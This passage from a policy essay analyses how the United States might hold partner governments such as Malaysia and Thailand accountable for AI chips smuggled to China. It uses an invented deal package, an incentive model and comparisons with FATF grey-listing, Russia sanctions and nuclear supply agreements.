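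This protection needs a limit, because the chips are still in China even if the government reports their loss. Without one, a government could lose 2,000 chips from every tranche, report them all and keep receiving more. In the invented package, BIS could pause all shipments if total losses passed 5 per cent, even if the government had reported them all, until the two sides agreed on stronger checks. The penalty for concealment would still have to be harsher, perhaps cancellation of the remaining tranches, so that a government near the limit would still be better off reporting its losses.

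### Effort and results

A condition can require the government to make an effort, by carrying out the agreed inspections, answering requests and investigating suspects, or it can require a result, such as fewer missing chips. In the second check of the invented package, the government met its effort conditions by acting against the suspect company. It would have failed a results condition that allowed losses of up to 1 per cent, and only recovering the chips could have fixed that.

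Effort is easier for a government to control, but also easier to fake. Malaysia would have met a condition that required only an export permit rule, even though no seizure or prosecution under its rule is publicly known. Negotiators can make faking harder by letting BIS choose which sites the government inspects. With the government's consent, they could also send a marked test pallet through a port to see whether customs officers open it.

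A prosecution quota is a poor condition because it would encourage weak charges. It would also have counted against Singapore's police for declining to charge Megaspeed's chief executive when they thought they had too little evidence. A fairer condition would require investigators to open a case within a set time and give reasons if they close it.

Washington ultimately cares about results, but they depend on much that the partner government doesn't control. Losses may fall because smugglers have moved to a neighbouring country, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect when controls cover only a few places. Recorded losses may also rise because inspectors have improved. If losses are below the 5 per cent limit, BIS should use results mainly to decide how many servers to check and which companies to exclude, and use the partner government's effort to decide whether the country receives its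 next tranche.

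## Should partner governments answer for diversion on their territory?

In January 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP argued in a letter to the White House that transit countries like Singapore should face strict licensing "absent a willingness to crack down" on shipments to China (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). Axios (2025) reported that they had asked earlier that month for "clear redlines" for any country that wanted American technology.

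The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a version of this idea in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that requires licences for five countries, warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The rule's summary gives no test for deciding when a government has tolerated evasion.

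The argument for holding governments accountable has five premises:

1. Much of the diversion passes through a few identifiable countries.
2. Their governments can reduce it more cheaply than Washington can.
3. They value access to AI chips enough to make the effort.
4. Washington can observe whether they are making it.
5. The diversion they prevent is worth more than the lost sales and goodwill.

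Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, accepts most of this. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" and wrote that its officials were tightening controls to keep their access to American chips. But he asked Washington to help Malaysia and did not ask for penalties. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also favour using chips as leverage, though they doubt that pressure on a few countries will work for long.

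### When a government has reason to act

A government has reason to enforce controls if it expects to lose less by enforcing them than by doing nothing. In symbols, the condition is C < p × V. C is the burden of enforcement, including lost business and trouble with Beijing. V is what the country would lose if Washington withheld the chips, and p is the chance that Washington notices the inaction and punishes it.

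V is much smaller than the price of the chips, because the country keeps the money it would have spent on them. It loses the profit, wages and tax that the chips would have generated. One tranche of the invented package is 25,000 chips worth $830 million. Suppose the country would have gained a tenth of that, or $83 million, and that enforcement costs $30 million, with $10 million going to officers and records and $20 million lost in business.

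| Situation | Chance inaction is noticed | Chance of punishment once noticed | Expected loss from inaction | Cost of acting | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | $35 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Threat nobody believes | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | $5 million | $30 million | No |
| Inaction is hard to see | 30 per cent | 70 per cent | $17 million | $30 million | No |
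| Hard to see, but US help halves the cost | 30 per cent | 70 per cent | $17 million | $15 million | Yes |

The threat fails when nobody believes it, even though Washington would notice the inaction as often as before. To make it work only by threatening a larger loss, Washington would have to raise the loss sixfold, to $500 million. Ministers would probably believe that threat even less, because American companies would lose far more sales if Washington carried it out.

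Even a believable threat can fail if the country may lose its chips despite cooperating. If the chance of that is s, the government gains only (p − s) × V by acting. With the numbers in the first row, enforcement stops being worthwhile once s is above about 6 per cent. A rule that halts a tranche over a single missing chip would wrongly punish an honest country far more often than that.

Malaysia has some reason to worry about this. In August 2025 a former BIS official suggested that the country's new export permit could lead Washington to exempt it from future chip rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Fifteen months later BIS imposed the same licence requirement on Malaysia as on Thailand, which had no comparable permit. BIS may have had good reason, since large numbers of expensive servers apparently kept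 leaving Malaysia for China. But a Malaysian minister who wanted money for more inspectors would struggle to show how the permit had helped the country.

Washington can more easily carry out a threat to withhold chips when they are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them to other buyers. Memory shortages were already expected to limit licensed sales to China in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). If supply catches up with demand, American companies will lose a sale with each refusal, and the threat will become less believable.

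### Smugglers can move to another country

The first premise is fairly well supported for now. The largest known cases ran through South-East Asia and Taiwan, and four of the five countries in the November rule are South-East Asian. But some of the supporting numbers are poor. In the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, Kit Conklin writes that half the AI chips shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 went on to China. He gives no basis for the figure and works for a company that sells compliance services.

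Even if the premise is true today, it may not stay true. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that BIS imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared diversion, and that smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia. They expect it to move again if the US tightens controls there, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. This history fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because South-East Asia's data centre boom would have attracted smugglers anyway by giving them a good excuse for large orders.

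Displacement reduces the benefit of enforcement but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose a government spends $30 million and stops 10,000 chips, but smugglers bring 6,000 of them into China through another country. The net reduction is 4,000 chips, and the cost per chip kept out of China rises from $3,000 to $7,500. That is still less than a quarter of the price per chip in the Zheng case.

Moving also takes time and exposes smugglers to new risks. They need another front company, another set of shippers and another data centre to name in the paperwork. An order for 5,000 servers looks ordinary in Johor but would attract attention in a country with hardly any AI data centres. India is a more worrying destination because its real demand is large enough to hide a big diversion.

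Washington can limit displacement by setting the same test for every country before smugglers arrive. The November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, so BIS does not need to start again for each one. But if the secretary adds a country only after a billion-dollar scheme is discovered there, smugglers will always have time to operate there first.

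### What enforcement costs a partner government

Local officials can often stop a smuggler without adopting American law. A Malaysian government source told The Straits Times that companies circumventing US controls usually also falsify customs or income declarations. "As long as we cripple the operations, Washington will be happy," the official said. Malaysian tax inspectors and customs officers already have the power to pursue false declarations, which US agents in Malaysia lack.

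Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum is more pessimistic. In Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, he argues that many governments in the region lack institutional capacity more than political will. A Chinese technology company may own a local data centre through several holding companies in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong, then change the arrangement after a merger. Identifying the ultimate parent company takes skills and records that several regulators don't have.

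This is a good reason not to hold a government responsible for every hidden owner. Customs officers can compare imports with exports and open suspicious boxes without knowing who owns a company in the Cayman Islands. BIS and the American seller can trace ownership before the sale, and the host government can supply local company records on request.

Washington could also pay for some of the missing capacity. Cotton proposed helping Malaysia screen foreign investors and the owners of new data centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features, which would reward honest importers immediately.

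Mako's distinction between will and capacity is too generous in some cases. A government with few trained inspectors may deserve help, but it can search its own customs records without them. Malaysia announced a check of its records only after the Megaspeed scandal broke. A condition should therefore first require the easy steps that a government could take immediately, and allow more time for those that need new staff.

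### How much chip access is worth

Malaysia's response to the November scandal suggests that access matters a great deal. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that, as investors waited for the new American rule, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips. Lenders were even quicker to react, and an investment banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation into a company.

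The banker's remark also shows that V can be larger than the value of the withheld chips. A data centre that can't borrow may never get built, even if BIS eventually grants its licence. This strengthens the threat, but Washington can't control the size of the loss as precisely as it controls the number of chips.

Buyers could turn to Chinese chips instead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that Washington may overestimate what its technology is worth to other governments, fail to reach deals and lose market share to China. For now, China has too few good chips for its own companies. *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, by Seer and Tseng, describes how Malaysia distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei chips in a national AI project in May 2025, soon after BIS issued new guidance. That suggests Malaysia valued its supply of American chips more than Huawei's, at least when it had to choose.

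The trade-offs in this choice will change if China produces more chips. Seer and Tseng, who work with a government-funded Taiwanese think tank, worry that outside policing could push Malaysia closer to China. They want Washington to offer a partnership on AI infrastructure in which data centres disclose their suppliers and customers. They also propose a list of trusted data centres, which operators would have a reason to join if it led to faster licences.

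Washington can weaken its case by demanding too much at once. The November rule combines action against smuggling with limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. 박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's data centres. Adding the rental limits raises C in the incentive condition, so a government that would have accepted the demand against smuggling alone might reject both.

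### Observing effort without taking over enforcement

Malaysia provided some visible evidence of effort in October 2026, when it intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips. The shipment had come from one Asian country, was bound for another and was falsely described as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia therefore now has at least one publicly known seizure since its permit rule took effect.

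At the Zheng price, the shipment would have contained about 46 servers, or 370 chips. Its value was about 0.1 per cent of the $11 billion in suspected smuggling that SemiAnalysis found in the 2026 trade statistics. A single seizure shows that officers can find servers behind a false label, but not how often they look. More seizures next year could mean better enforcement or more smuggling. The number of outgoing shipments that officers opened would measure effort better.

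Collecting such evidence raises the question of sovereignty. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that inspections by US officials would challenge a host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. It says data centres would become a kind of "enclave", still on local soil but increasingly under American management. The article was about a draft rule that the Commerce Department has since withdrawn, but the objection applies equally to inspections under a chip deal.

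A government can consent to inspections, as it does when it admits nuclear inspectors, and this answers the strictly legal part of the objection. Consent is less reassuring politically when one country sells nearly all the best chips and can make refusal very damaging. Negotiators could address much of this concern by having local officers carry out inspections while BIS chooses the sites and checks the results. Inspectors would need serial numbers and proof that the chips work, but would have no reason to read customers' data.

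The demands should also be closely tied to the chips. Washington can reasonably expect to know what happened to a server it allowed a country to buy, but it has a much weaker claim to decide which other investors that country may accept. According to the Fudan article, the United Arab Emirates accepted conditions including the removal of Huawei equipment, which goes well beyond accounting for American chips. Such terms make it easier for critics to describe anti-smuggling work as a cover for keeping China out.

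### Honest buyers and Washington's own sales

Country-wide penalties hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that after the Super Micro charges, US senators urged the government to pause or reconsider all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips to China and to intermediaries in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. With such a pause, a university in Kuala Lumpur could have lost its order because of a front company in Bangkok.

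Penalties on individual companies avoid much of this harm. In the invented package, BIS withheld only the suspect company's 4,000 chips. Stopping the whole tranche would have cost American sellers over six times as much, and honest companies would have learned that good records were useless. Country-wide penalties make sense only when the government obstructs an inspection, hides losses or repeatedly fails to act, because without them the owners of a penalized front company can keep registering new companies there.

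Partner governments can also ask why they should police American products when American companies made the first sale. They have a point, especially as prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of arranging false sales himself. But the seller's duty doesn't replace the host government's, because the host government can still stop the servers from being diverted after the seller has failed to refuse the order. Washington will find it easier to ask partner governments to do this if it visibly enforces the rules on American sellers.

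The licensed sale of H200s to China is harder to defend. The original policy could have allowed the export of up to 900,000 H200s' worth of computing power, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. A Malaysian customs officer could reasonably wonder why it is dangerous for H200s to reach China through Malaysia if the United States licenses their sale there.

There are partial answers. Only about 40,000 licensed H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Washington knows the declared buyers, can impose conditions and still refuses to license the stronger Blackwell chips. Smugglers also supply Blackwells, and nobody has vetted their buyers. But if Washington approved sales close to the original ceiling, stopping H200s in Malaysia would do little to limit China's computing power, and it would be unreasonable to ask Malaysia to give up much to do so.

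The timing of American decisions adds to the suspicion. BIS issued its November rule as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often makes technology threats before such meetings, and that the rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. According to the Fudan article, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, had criticised the draft global rule because he feared the administration wanted it for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

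If partner governments think Washington will trade away the rule in a deal, they won't expect to be punished for inaction or rewarded for effort. They also need to know what the rule requires. Two days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia was still asking American officials how the licensing would work, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

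### The money-laundering grey list

The closest comparison is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries review each government's laws and how well it applies them. If FATF finds serious weaknesses, it can put the country on a public "grey list" and agree with its government on a plan of reforms with deadlines. The country leaves the list after completing the plan and passing an on-site visit.

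In their 2021 IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated how much lower capital inflows were when a country was on the grey list. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that discourage investors, so the researchers used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political characteristics to control for.

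Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company builds or buys a business, and purchases of shares and bonds each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP. Other inflows, such as bank loans, fell slightly more. These effects are very large, but some of the reduction may come from problems that the data did not capture. FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and investors may notice a government's weaknesses before it is listed.

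An earlier study for the Center for Global Development, by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records of international bank payments and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent no fewer. This also suggests that listing hurts countries, although payments and capital inflows are different measures.

Neither study shows that the harm reduces money laundering. Julia Morse's 2019 article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* comes closer by examining what governments did. She found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, as Malaysia's export permit shows.

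Pakistan's experience shows the value of telling a country how to get off the list. FATF listed Pakistan in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after it completed 34 agreed actions. The process was slow and Pakistani officials complained of political bias, but they knew what remained to be done. The November chip rule would give the five countries a better reason to act if BIS published a similar list of actions for each.

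Two differences limit the comparison. FATF's members, including the United States, assess one another against a common standard, whereas a chip list would be the judgement of one government with companies to protect and a rivalry with China. FATF's penalty also comes from the reactions of thousands of banks and investors, so it doesn't depend on one politician's willingness to impose it. Lenders' reaction in Malaysia suggests a chip list could have a similar effect, but only in countries where investors want to build data centres.

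### Pressure over goods sent on to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned exports of electronics and other goods useful to its army. Some trade soon shifted to other routes. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a 2023 paper for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov compared Western exports to Russia with exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia. Exports to these regions rose as exports to Russia fell, and they rose more sharply for sanctioned goods. The increase offset only a small part of the fall in exports to Russia.

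American and European officials visited the transit countries, gave them a common list of goods to watch and sanctioned individual companies. In 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban sales of particular goods to an entire country that failed to stop evasion, but did not use it in the following two years. Kazakhstan introduced electronic tracking of goods, and Turkey restricted some transit trade.

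In the 2024 report *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Olena Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level in the first ten months of 2023. Much of the trade had shifted to suppliers in mainland China and Hong Kong, where Western governments had less influence.

In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many banks in China and Turkey then delayed or refused Russian payments. Nathaniel Sher, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, found that within a few months of their December peak, China's monthly exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia had fallen by about half. Measuring from a peak month exaggerates the fall, and traders later found other ways to pay. But the threat to banks evidently had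 a quicker effect than earlier appeals to governments.

AI servers should be easier to control than these goods, many of which were cheap parts from dozens of manufacturers. One company designs most of the relevant AI chips, and a single server costs as much as a house. Malaysia also has no customs union with China like the one Kazakhstan has with Russia. But the chips are already going to China, which did the most to undermine the Russia controls, and pressure on a transit government can't bring a server back once it reaches Hong Kong.

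The Russian experience also suggests asking banks to help. A bank that finances a $50 million server order can ask for evidence of who the end user is, and it has more to lose than a shell company does. A partner government could require such checks under its own banking rules without adopting US export law.

### Nuclear supply agreements

Conditions on recipient governments have the longest history in nuclear supply. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must normally have an agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors or nuclear fuel. The agreement must normally meet nine conditions, including that the recipient accept international inspections, promise not to use the material for weapons and get American consent before transferring it to anyone else. If the recipient tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, Washington can demand the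 equipment and material back.

These terms followed India's test of a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and described the test as a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. Congress tightened the American rules in 1978.

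Nicholas Miller's 2014 article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* tested whether such threats work, using statistical analysis and a case study of Taiwan. He found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after Washington made its threats more credible in the late 1970s. The countries that still went ahead mostly had little to lose from American sanctions. Researchers who counted only the sanctions Washington imposed thought the policy had failed, because they missed the governments that gave up before being sanctioned.

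Miller's finding supports the incentive condition, and it is a reason not to judge a chip deal by how many tranches BIS withholds. But he could compare only a few countries, and those countries often depended on American military protection too. When Taiwan considered defying Washington, for example, it risked losing that protection as well as its reactor fuel.

Nuclear suppliers also have leverage that chip sellers lack, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while an AI server can run for years without another delivery from Nvidia. To get similar leverage, an American chip deal would have to keep the buyer dependent on later shipments, repairs or software updates, and repairs become less valuable as the chips age.

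Exceptions can damage even a long-established system. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civil nuclear trade with India, although India remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had offered to open more civilian sites to inspectors, and Washington wanted a closer partnership. The bargain may have been sensible, but it showed other governments that strategic importance could earn an exemption. If India became the next route for smuggled AI chips, Washington would again be tempted to exempt it.

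### Duties on sellers, checks on chips and limits on countries

The US government could act without relying on partner governments by placing stricter duties on sellers, requiring checks built into the chips or limiting how many chips each country can buy. The alleged Super Micro scheme is a useful test of these alternatives.

| Approach | What it could have done about Company-1 | Where it could have failed |
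|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties on sellers | Made Super Micro confirm power and space before shipping | Senior staff allegedly helped the buyer |
| Chip-based checks | Shown that thousands of servers never reported from the site | Somebody still had to visit the warehouse |
| Broader country limits | Capped large orders from Thailand | Smugglers could divide orders or use another country |
| Duties on the host government | Compared Nvidia imports with unmarked boxes leaving | Thailand has a narrow export law and might not have acted |

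CNAS focuses on sellers and chips. It points out that BIS could already use export licences to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Private suppliers can impose conditions faster than governments can. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

Conklin argues that location checks would let BIS target violators without penalising honest companies. He is right that they are more precise than country-wide limits. Tao Burga's proposal at rebuilding.tech would go further by making diverted chips less useful, for example by selling chips in fixed sets. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. They can't for chips that never respond to location checks, because somebody still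 has to visit the site.

Broader country limits deal better with displacement because smugglers can't escape them just by crossing one border. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would keep three tiers of countries, with more allies in the top one. A company in a middle-tier country could buy about 300 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. To allow for better chips, this limit would double annually for three years, reaching 2,400 by the fourth year. That is above the old rule's 1,700, though it amounts to fewer than 1,000 B200s.

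Such limits also apply to many countries with no known smuggling problem, and BIS would have to process their licences. The November rule formally rescinded the old worldwide scheme, so restoring tiers would take a new rule. A light version could still help. Small orders would need no licence, large ones would need one anywhere outside the closest allies, and a government could earn faster approval by keeping a registry and admitting inspectors. This would reduce what smugglers gain by moving to a country that nobody is watching.

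Seller duties and chip-based checks should come first because they place most of the work on companies that profit from the trade and don't require a foreign parliament to change the law. They would also produce the evidence a host government needs, such as the address of a site where thousands of chips have never responded to a check. If officials then refuse for two months to inspect the site, Washington has a fair reason to withhold the country's next shipment, but its reason is much weaker if nobody told them where the chips were supposed to be.
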